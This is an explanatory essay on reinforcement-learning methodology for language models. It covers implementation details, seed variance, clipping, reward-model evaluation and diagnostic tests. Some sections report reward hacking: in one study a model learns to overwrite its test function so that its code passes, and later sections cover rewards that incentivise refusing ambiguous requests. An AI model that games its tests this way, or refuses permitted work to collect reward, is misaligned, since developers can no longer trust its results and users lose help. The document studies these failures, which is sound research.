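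In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from code details. They listed nine features of the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. They trained both algorithms with and without such features, using at least 80 agents for each average.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
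|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the code details and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. When neither has the details, PPO trails by 56 points on the first task and leads by 99 and 88 on the other two. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 and 47 on the first two tasks and trails by 224 on the third, Humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the details. Engstrom and colleagues also say that the core algorithm has no significant effect when the details are held constant, but that is hard to reconcile with the Humanoid result.

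One of the details is reward scaling, which divides each new reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. If the standard deviation is 50, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1. This lets the same learning rate suit tasks with very different scores, but the divisor changes as the policy improves, so the same action can earn a larger or smaller scaled reward at different times in training.

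Another code detail is value-function clipping, which limits how far the value function's predictions can move in one round of updates. Suppose the old prediction was 0.5, the target is 1 and the limit is 0.2. Once the prediction passes 0.7, the loss no longer moves it towards the target. If rewards were unscaled and returns ran into the thousands, the same limit would barely let the value function move towards its targets. The effect of value clipping therefore depends on reward scaling, and copying only one of them may produce a worse algorithm than copying neither.

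Of the four implementation details tested, reward scaling, the networks' initial weights and a falling learning rate each had a significant effect. The divergence between successive PPO policies rose throughout training without the details, but with them it peaked halfway through and then fell.

The standard code also clips rewards to a range such as −10 to 10, so a raw penalty of −100 that reaches that step becomes −10. Two programs given the same reward function can therefore train on different rewards.

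RL code for language models has equivalent details, such as dividing the loss by response length or applying the update to retrieved passages. Even the code that sets the seed can fail, as it did in the study of 51 algorithms.

### Reward hacking that depends on the seed

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* presents two environments in which the language model Qwen3-4B learns to hack its reward. In the coding environment, the model can overwrite the function that tests its program. Before RL, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO, it hacked about 79% of the time on test problems.

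In every run with the loophole and no countermeasure, the model learned the hack, usually within 80 to 100 steps. At the starting rate of 0.09%, 256 responses per step produce about 18 attempts in the first 80 steps, so the model is very unlikely to miss the loophole.

The seed mattered much more once the researchers added imperfect countermeasures. Most runs then ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40–60%. Under one countermeasure, hacking averaged 15% over three seeds, but only one run had learned the hack. If the other two stayed near zero, that run hacked about 45% of the time, and none of the three was near the 15% average. The researchers concluded that a single run would often have misled them.

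Three runs are also too few to rule out a failure of this kind. If a countermeasure fails on a third of seeds, all three runs will show no failure about 30% of the time. When a behaviour either takes over or doesn't appear, averages and standard errors hide the problem, so it is better to report each run separately.

### Clipping range and learning rate

GRPO's clipping range limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this ratio is a poor measure of how much probability has moved. With a limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 1% far exceeds the limit because it is a 100-fold increase, even though the change is less than one percentage point. Cutting a token's probability from 99% to 80% moves 19 points but stays within the limit. The width of the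 range therefore mainly controls how quickly rare tokens can change.

Clipping may affect how a model reasons as well as how fast it learns. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens GRPO clipped most often during mathematics training included many numbers and symbols, along with words such as "Wait" and "Since".

They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base using GRPO with several upper limits, keeping the lower limit at 0.2, and the learning curves varied noticeably. Their method, DPPO, limits an estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved. It performed about equally well at thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 in one version and from 0.05 to 0.15 in another. This is reasonable evidence that GRPO depends on its upper limit. The evidence that DPPO is robust to its threshold is weaker, because the thresholds cover a narrow range and the test used one model and one dataset.

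The upper and lower limits have different effects. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qi and colleagues removed one or both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and removing both worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but sped up learning only slightly. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed.

Clipping ranges also don't transfer between algorithms. GSPO clips on the average change per token over a whole response, so it needs much tighter limits than GRPO. The upper limit of 0.25% in the LUSPO experiments lets a 1,000-token response become about 12 times as likely. GRPO's usual limit of 20% would let it become about $10^{79}$ times as likely, which is effectively no limit. Conversely, using GSPO's range in GRPO would clip any token whose probability had moved by a fraction of a percent.

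The learning rate can also affect behaviour, as it did in the multiplication experiment when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem.

### When sampling and training software disagree

A basic policy-gradient update assumes that training is on-policy, meaning that the samples come from the policy being updated. Most projects generate text with one program, built for speed, and calculate gradients with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The samples therefore come from a slightly different policy from the one being updated, so training is off-policy from the first update.

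*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces this mismatch to the low precision of BF16, the standard number format for training language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.008) apart. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each addition, both additions are lost and the result is 1. If it adds the two small numbers together first, the result is 1.0078. Real programs add enormous numbers of terms in different orders, so small differences between their results are common.

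FP16, an older format that is the same size as BF16, has steps eight times finer and gives 1.0059 in either order. The paper recommends switching to it for RL. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers than BF16, which makes pretraining less stable, but the paper considers a wide range less important in RL.

Small errors add up over a long response. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, the total for a 10,000-token response has a standard deviation of 1. The probabilities they assign to the whole response then commonly differ by a factor of nearly 3. Multiplying the update by the ratio of the two probabilities would correct for this, but ratios for whole responses are very noisy, so developers usually correct each token separately, which leaves some bias.

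Qi and colleagues tested training stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. With methods that did not limit the size of policy changes, the model's probabilities drifted further from the sampling program's, and training eventually collapsed despite a very low learning rate. DPPO stayed stable and came close to 100% accuracy.

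Changing one line of code could reverse that result. A program can measure how far the policy has moved from either the probabilities recorded during sampling or those the training program recalculates afterwards. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to the recalculated ones, it collapsed too. They used BF16 to expose such problems and took four updates per batch, so these runs probably overstate how often ordinary training fails.

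As noted earlier, clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling if the program recalculates the old probabilities. If it uses the recorded ones instead, the ratios start slightly away from 1, most of all for rare tokens, so a few may exceed the clipping limit on that first update.

Off-policy data can also come from reusing a batch for several updates, or from generating new responses while an update is still running. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, compared GRPO with their own method on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In seven off-policy comparisons across two learning rates, their method always scored higher, by up to 2.58 percentage points. In a separate on-policy comparison, the two methods had similar accuracy. An algorithm's advantage can therefore depend on how the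 software schedules sampling and training.

### Measuring sensitivity to tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the gain from tuning it separately for each task instead of using the best single setting for all of them:

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Gamma(e,h).$$

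Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of tasks and $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the average score on task $e$ with hyperparameter setting $h$. Scores are rescaled so that the 5th percentile of results on each task becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Otherwise, tasks with large rewards would dominate the average.

The following made-up scores show how the measure works for two algorithms with two settings each.

| Algorithm and setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
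|---|---|---|---|
| X, setting 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| X, setting 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Y, setting 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Y, setting 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |

X averages 0.85 when tuned for each task and 0.65 with its best single setting, so its sensitivity is 0.20. Y averages 0.75 when tuned for each task and 0.725 with one setting, so its sensitivity is 0.025. X is better when it can be tuned on every task, and otherwise Y is better.

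Adkins and colleagues applied the measure of hyperparameter sensitivity to variants of PPO that normalise observations, values or advantages, using over 4.3 million runs on simulated robots. The variants that raised PPO's tuned performance also made it more sensitive to hyperparameters, although researchers often say that normalisation makes an algorithm easier to tune. This suggests that some published improvements depend on more tuning.

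Hyperparameters can matter even when $\Phi$ is low. If an algorithm fails on every task unless the learning rate is exactly 0.0003, one setting suits all the tasks and $\Phi$ is zero. To detect this kind of sensitivity, researchers plot performance against the hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm as insensitive if the curve is reasonably flat over a wide range, and highly sensitive if performance changes greatly within a narrow one. The clipping experiment by Qi and colleagues tests this kind of sensitivity, which $\Phi$ doesn't measure.

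### How unequal tuning creates a false ranking

Suppose the inventor of X tunes it for each task and runs Y with setting 1. X wins by 0.85 to 0.70. If the inventor of Y instead tunes Y and runs X with setting 1, Y wins by 0.75 to 0.60. Both results are accurate, but the ranking depends on which algorithm was tuned.

Tuning one algorithm more than another can make it look better even if the settings make no difference. Suppose ten settings are equally good and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten single runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true mean. An equally good rival that gets only one run will therefore appear about 1.5 points worse on average. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias.

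Engstrom and colleagues' comparison has some of this problem. They took PPO's code details from an existing codebase, but for TRPO they searched for the best combination of details and added a schedule for the KL limit. The wider search may explain part of TRPO's lead on Humanoid.

A fairer way to compare algorithms is to give each one the same number of trial runs over a sensible range of settings, then test the chosen settings on new seeds. Giving every algorithm the same settings isn't fair, because a value that suits one may make another perform very badly, as the GSPO example shows.

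Most public evidence on language models comes from open models, typically with 0.5 to 30 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far these results apply to the largest models. Researchers also measure accuracy more often than behaviour, so a report that a hyperparameter made little difference usually means only that the scores were similar.

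## What does a trained policy reveal about the quality of its reward model?

Developers often judge a reward model by training a policy on it and testing the policy. The test measures how well the reward model works with one optimiser and one starting model. It measures the quality of the reward model alone only if candidate reward models would rank in the same order with other optimisers and starting models, and in published comparisons they often don't.

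A policy can turn out badly because its reward model ranks responses wrongly, so that more proxy reward doesn't bring more gold reward. It can also turn out badly when the ranking is right, if the scores differ so little that training makes slow progress. (A good result is ambiguous too, since the run may never have found the reward model's flaws.)

### Same ranking, different spacing

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, while the speed of policy-gradient training depends on it. They measure the spacing by the reward variance,

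$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Only responses that the policy actually samples contribute much to it.

Suppose a policy can give four responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Probability | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1 | −1 |
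| Poor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Fair | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

X and Y both rank the responses perfectly and use the whole range from −1 to 1, but Y uses nearly all of it to separate gibberish from everything else. The reward variance is 0.11 under X and 0.000044 under Y. Advantages are 50 times smaller under Y, so training that follows the exact gradient with no KL penalty takes 50 times as long to reach the same policy. Anyone who stopped both runs after the same number of steps would conclude that X was the better reward model.

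With a KL penalty, longer training doesn't close the gap between X and Y. At β = 0.05, the ratio rule multiplies the reference policy's odds of the good response over the poor one by almost half a billion under X but only 1.5 under Y.

The choice of algorithm can remove the difference. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives X and Y identical advantages in any group without gibberish. Adam also undoes much of a uniform shrinkage. But it can't correct a reward model that separates responses well on some prompts and poorly on others, because it rescales the combined update from all prompts. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same limitation, and it didn't change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues.

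### Accurate but slow

Razin and colleagues prove three theorems about the effect of variance. All three assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the second and third also assume a policy that stores a separate score for each response.

According to the first theorem, low variance guarantees slow learning. The time until the average reward rises by a given amount is at least proportional to

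$$\left(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

This holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound can be loose. In the example, Y's variance is 2,500 times smaller than X's, which raises the minimum time by a factor of about 14, but the actual slowdown is a factor of 50.

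The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while an inaccurate one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly raises it fast. The inaccurate model works because it scores a single good response far above all the others. Its mistakes about the rest hardly matter, provided that the policy already produces the good response reasonably often. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is harmful.

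The third theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the starting policy. For example, suppose there are two good responses, and each of two reward models gives a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first response learns quickly from the reward model that favours that response and very slowly from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second response.

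To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with RLOO, using ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. They also trained five proxy reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying how many pairs came from the policy's own responses instead of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses. A sixth reward model kept the gold reward's exact ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on the same scale before measuring variance.

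| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies did. Across the six reward models other than the gold reward, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

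Six points are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. The five trained proxies also rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so they can't show which of the two helped. The squeezed reward separates the two because the researchers built it to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The experiment shows that low variance can make an accurate reward model ineffective for training, but leaves open how often this happens with ordinary reward models.

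The results also depended on when training stopped. During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Short runs therefore favour reward models that improve the policy quickly, while resistance to exploitation matters more in long runs.

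### Reward models that suit one policy and not another

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, running each combination three times. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed between starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward. It did not produce the best gold reward because it was too inaccurate.

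Rewards from automatic checks have the same problem, since their variance is zero in any group where all responses pass or all fail. Partial credit can restore some variance. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, the reward for terminal tasks is the fraction of the checker's criteria that a solution meets.

Whether partial credit helps depends on the starting policy. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formatting rules. One reward gave half a point for each rule satisfied, while the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. When the model began with similar chances of satisfying each rule, both rewards tended to work well. When one rule was much easier for the model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that rule, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. They also found cases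 where the all-or-nothing reward failed and partial credit succeeded. Someone who tested only one starting model could easily have concluded that either reward was the better design, depending on the model they chose.

### Best-of-N and PPO as rival judges

Testing a reward model with best-of-N takes less compute than testing it with RL, because the same sampled responses can be reused for every reward model. Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses, so X and Y would give identical results. With eight samples, both would return the good response 57% of the time, which is how often it appears at least once. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

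In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used both tests. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on mathematics, coding, factual questions and other tasks. The benchmark resembles a small best-of-N test, which probably explains part of the correlation.

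They then used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model based on Llama, with PPO. The table shows five of them. The two right-hand columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can be compared only within a column. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

| Reward model's base and preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
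| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork and Tulu data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row has the highest best-of-16 score of the 17, yet PPO training with it barely improved the policy. The reward model in the fourth row is mediocre by the first two measures, but training with it produced one of the best policies.

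PPO scores exposed the very bad reward models but didn't distinguish among the decent ones. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and had suitable training prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO scores all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between their best-of-16 and PPO scores is about −0.1. A developer who used PPO scores to choose among these nine would be relying mostly on noise.

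Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to a mismatch between the reward model and the PPO setup. PPO worked badly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model, but this doesn't by itself explain why a mismatched reward model does so well at best-of-16 on the same policy's responses.

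Over-optimisation is one possible explanation, because PPO can usually diverge further from the reference than best-of-16, whose divergence can't exceed about 1.8. But the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a policy that improved and then declined should still have shown a gain. Low reward variance would fit the lack of early progress better, but they didn't measure it. They repeated the mismatched runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained, though a higher coefficient would have tested over-optimisation more directly.

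Best-of-N results also depend on the policy. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to generate the 16 responses because stronger models answered correctly so often that the choice of reward model made little difference.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared benchmark results with user votes. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each of nine reward models to turn these responses into preference pairs for DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three unmodified models.

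The best policy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before training. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but their error ranges overlapped with its own. Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the policies' scores, and the new benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine policies, so the best measures probably look better than they would on new policies.

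The experiment tests only how a reward model ranks responses. The preferred response in each pair was the one with the highest score, and the rejected one was picked at random from the ranking. Two reward models that ranked the responses identically would have produced the same DPO training data. Accuracy was therefore more likely to predict the outcome here than with PPO, which also uses the size of the scores. Frick and colleagues caution that their results apply to one base model and one algorithm.

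In 2026, Shang and colleagues ran a larger test with RL. They trained four language models with RLOO on each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured the gain in gold reward. A reward model's ordinary accuracy predicted this gain poorly, so they revised the measure to ignore errors that shouldn't affect training. Suppose a policy's average reward is 0.5, and a reward model gives 0.1 to the better of two responses and 0.2 to the worse. The order is wrong, but the revised measure doesn't count this as an error, because both responses have negative advantages and training makes both less likely.

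It usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to responses the policy rarely produces didn't consistently help. The gold reward was again ArmoRM, which may be a weak stand-in for human judgement. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the policy trained on ArmoRM's preferences scored 1189, which was not clearly better than the starting model's score. But Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with another gold reward and with a GPT model as judge.

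How well a benchmark seems to predict policy performance therefore depends on the algorithm. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that its scores track improvements in coding and mathematics, but it measured those improvements using best-of-N. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its scores with results from both best-of-N and PPO, and claims a much higher correlation than other benchmarks achieve.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) proposes measuring regret, which is how much worse a policy does when it trains on the proxy instead of the gold reward. This is a fairer measure than the policy's raw score, because a weak optimiser lowers both policies' scores. To get many comparisons from a few reward models, the method treats each one in turn as the gold reward and the others as proxies, so ten reward models give 90 pairs. The pairs aren't independent, since each reward model appears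 in 18 of them. Regret still depends on the optimiser. In the early passes of the Pythia experiment, the best proxy would have had negative regret.

### Comparing frontiers instead of single runs

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models over many training settings in a study of policies that gain reward by writing longer answers without making them better. Language models used as judges often favour long answers too, so a high score from a judge can reflect the same problem.

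One study trained policies with different learning rates, KL coefficients, clipping ranges, batch sizes and limits on the reward. It scored each policy based on how often a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's, and plotted this score against the policy's average response length. The upper edge of the points is the Pareto front, which shows the best score reached at each length by policies trained with a given reward model.

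Suppose reward model P produces policies that score 56 at 200 tokens and 62 at 240, while Q produces policies that score 59 at 200 tokens and 65 at 240. A researcher who compared P's longer policy with Q's shorter one would find P ahead by 3 points, although Q is 3 points better at either length. One run per reward model isn't enough to show Q's advantage at equal length, because the length of each policy's responses depends on the run's settings. Using the same settings for both reward models doesn't fix this, since the same KL coefficient restrains a policy more when the reward differences are smaller.

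The ODIN reward model has two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be independent of it. RL uses only the second. ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's with both PPO and ReMax, a REINFORCE variant that uses the reward of the policy's most likely response as its baseline. The ordinary reward model was tested in more runs, including some with limits on the reward or explicit length penalties. More runs tend to raise a front by luck alone, so the larger search favoured the ordinary reward model, which makes ODIN's lead more convincing.

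The sweep also shows how much the optimiser can change the results when the reward model stays the same. A larger KL coefficient prevented excessive length but lowered the score. A narrower clipping range raised the front by about 2.5 points when the reward had no limit, but the pattern was complicated when the reward was limited. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

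Measuring a front takes many training runs. Trying every combination of three values for each of the five settings would take 243 runs per reward model, before repeats with new seeds. A front also describes the best result a developer could get, so a reward model that works at only one combination of settings in a hundred can have an excellent front. A plot against length controls only for length, so if a reward model encouraged flattery and the judge scored flattery highly, the front would be higher.

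*PoEM* (2026) proposes a cheaper route, which predicts the policy that RL would produce from policies already trained on other rewards. By the tilting formula, if a new reward is $a\,r_1+b\,r_2$, the optimal policies satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=a\log\frac{\pi^*_1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+b\log\frac{\pi^*_2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\text{constant},$$

provided that β is the same throughout. The method also applies this kind of combination to rewards that aren't exact sums of earlier ones, where it is only an approximation. It could help developers screen many reward models before training on a few. But the formula describes optimal policies, and a reward model like Y can fall far short of its optimum in a run of ordinary length.

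## Which tests separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser?

When a trained policy behaves unexpectedly, a developer can change the reward, the optimiser or both. Five tests can help decide which: scoring matched pairs of responses, selecting the reference policy's responses by reward, training on an uninformative reward, changing the optimiser while keeping the reward, and training with each combination of several rewards and optimisers. Scoring a few responses takes almost no compute, while testing every combination can take dozens of training runs, so it makes sense to run the tests in this order and stop once the answer is clear enough.

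### Score matched pairs

One test is to score two responses that differ only in the behaviour in question. If the response with the behaviour scores higher, the reward favours it directly. An exact-match reward, for example, doesn't directly favour a second search, because it scores only the final answer.

The responses being compared have to differ only in the behaviour being tested, because rewards often have several terms. One of the rewards used by Yao and colleagues gave 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, deducted 0.01 per word, and added 0.1 to any response of more than five words. A 10-word refusal therefore scored 2.0 and a 60-word answer scored 0. Refusing accounts for 1.5 points of that gap, and length accounts for the other 0.5.

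The same reward detected refusals by matching phrases such as "unable to". A helpful answer to a harmless request scored 3 points less if it contained such a phrase. Scoring two answers that differ only in that phrase is enough to find a flaw like this.

Matched pairs can miss an indirect incentive, because two responses with the same final answer can't show whether a behaviour makes a right answer more likely. To test whether a second search does, a researcher could stop the model after its first search, make it search again in half of the continuations and answer immediately in the other half, then compare the average rewards.

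You also can't tell from a gap in score how much training will change the policy. Another reward in the same study favoured *answering* ambiguous requests, by at least 0.35 points when responses were of equal length. If the incentive to refuse were the main problem with ambiguous requests, adding them to the data should have caused much less extra hacking under this second reward. Adding them raised the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate by 5.5 points under the first reward and 5.1 under the second, and the 4-billion-parameter model's by 6.1 and 3.3 points. The increase was smaller under the second reward for both models, as the scores predict, but each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the data can't confirm the difference.

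### The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate

Yao and colleagues also scored pairs that weren't matched, each with one response from the trained policy and one from the model before RL. They used these scores to calculate the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, a measure that supplements the five tests:

$$\mathrm{NRFR}=\Pr\left[\,y_{\mathrm{RL}}\text{ is a hack}\;\middle|\;r(y_{\mathrm{RL}})>r(y_{\mathrm{start}})\,\right],$$

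where $y_{\mathrm{start}}$ is the starting model's response to the same request and a larger model judges what counts as a hack. Suppose the trained policy hacks on 40 of 100 requests. It scores higher than the starting model on 50 of the 100, and 30 of those 50 responses are hacks. The NRFR is 60%, compared with an overall hacking rate of 40%.

In several of Yao and colleagues' GRPO runs, the NRFR exceeded the overall rate. Failures therefore coincided with gains in reward over the starting model, which is good evidence of a flaw in the reward. They also conclude that RL "actively creates" failures, but the NRFR can't show that.

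The NRFR can exceed the overall hack rate without any training. Suppose a model hacks 20% of the time, and hacks score 1 while everything else scores 0. If we draw two responses from this model and label the second one "trained", the second can score higher only if it is a hack, so the NRFR is 100% while the overall hack rate is still 20%.

The definition also doesn't require the starting model's response to be acceptable. If the starting model refuses a harmless request in 25 words and the trained policy refuses it in 8, the length penalty gives the trained policy the higher score, and the refusal counts as newly rewarded. Adding that requirement would fix this.

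Separate evidence does suggest that training made responses worse. With the 2-billion-parameter model and the first reward, a judge rated the trained policy's responses on average 0.98 points lower than the starting model's on a ten-point scale. But even a corrected NRFR would describe the policy that one optimiser produced, and wouldn't show that every optimiser would produce the same failures from that reward.

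### Select from the reference policy's own responses

The second test asks whether the behaviour becomes more common when a researcher selects responses by reward, with no RL at all. Best-of-N is the simplest way to do this. The weights used earlier to estimate the limit on reward work too, because they can predict any property of a response. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. For a given prompt, the optimal policy under a KL penalty changes the rate of the behaviour by

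$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(b)-\Pr_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(b)=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(b(y),\;\frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}\right).$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this with a second reward in place of $b$. If that second reward is the gold reward, the formula predicts before training whether the optimal policy would be better or worse than the reference.

Suppose the reference double-checks its work in 20% of its responses to a prompt, and is right 60% of the time when it does and 30% when it doesn't. Then 33% of its right answers include a double-check. A reward for correctness is therefore enough to make double-checking more common, but the optimal policy can't double-check more than 33% of the time, however small β is. If RL produces a policy that double-checks 95% of its answers, much of the increase must come from how training reached that policy.

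Selection has to happen separately for each prompt. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. It double-checks 50% of its answers to the easy prompt and 10% of its answers to the hard one, whether or not they are right. If a researcher pools equal numbers of responses to the two prompts, double-checking appears in 30% of all answers but 46% of right ones, only because most right answers come from the easy prompt.

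A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The behaviour may be too rare to appear in the sample, and at small values of β a few high-scoring responses dominate the estimate. Selection also can't reproduce effects that arise when training on one prompt changes the answers to others.

### Train on a reward with no information

If the behaviour also appears after training on random rewards, the optimiser, prompts and starting model are enough to produce it. If it appears only with the real reward, it depends on information in that reward, though the reward may not favour it directly. For example, learning to solve harder problems might lengthen responses even if the reward ignores length.

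With a constant reward, only the parts of GRPO's objective that don't depend on the reward, such as an entropy bonus, can change the policy. Under PPO, errors in the value function can change it too. Random rewards also produce noisy updates, so they can reveal biases from clipping that a constant reward would not.

The random reward should be positive about as often as the real one. A fair coin is a poor match for a verifier that accepts 5% of answers. One solution is to shuffle the real rewards among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the distribution of rewards but removes their link to the content of each response.

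A reward that is irrelevant to the task can still favour particular behaviour, unlike one decided by a coin toss, so it isn't necessarily a neutral control. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to follow an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which steps were safe. With a reward only for reaching the goal, agents with five kinds of memory network succeeded 14–20% of the time. Adding a tiny reward for re-entering known tiles cut this to 2–7%. Pacing back and forth forever earns only about 0.16 after discounting, compared with 1 for the goal, but the agents find the small reward much sooner.

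### Keep the reward and change the optimiser

A researcher can train several policies on the same reward, changing the algorithm, the KL coefficient, exploration or training length one at a time. If the behaviour changes by more than it does between seeds, the optimiser affects it. If the behaviour persists, the reward becomes a more likely cause, but so does anything else the runs share, such as the starting model. Three policy-gradient methods that start from one checkpoint are not a broad sample of optimisers, so a behaviour that persists across them may still depend on the optimiser.

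Equal tuning has to allow for algorithms with different numbers of hyperparameters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two algorithms get six configurations each. The algorithm with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, and the algorithm with two is tested at every combination of three values of one and two of the other. Researchers also have to decide what they are tuning for. If they pick the settings with the highest proxy reward, they may favour those that produce the most hacking. If they pick the settings with the least hacking, their selection partly determines the result they wanted to test.

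Using the same seeds for both optimisers can make the comparison more precise, because some seeds give poor results with both. If paired results have a correlation of 0.8, analysing the differences within pairs cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of five. The benefit may be smaller for language models, which usually start from the same checkpoint and soon sample different text even with the same seed.

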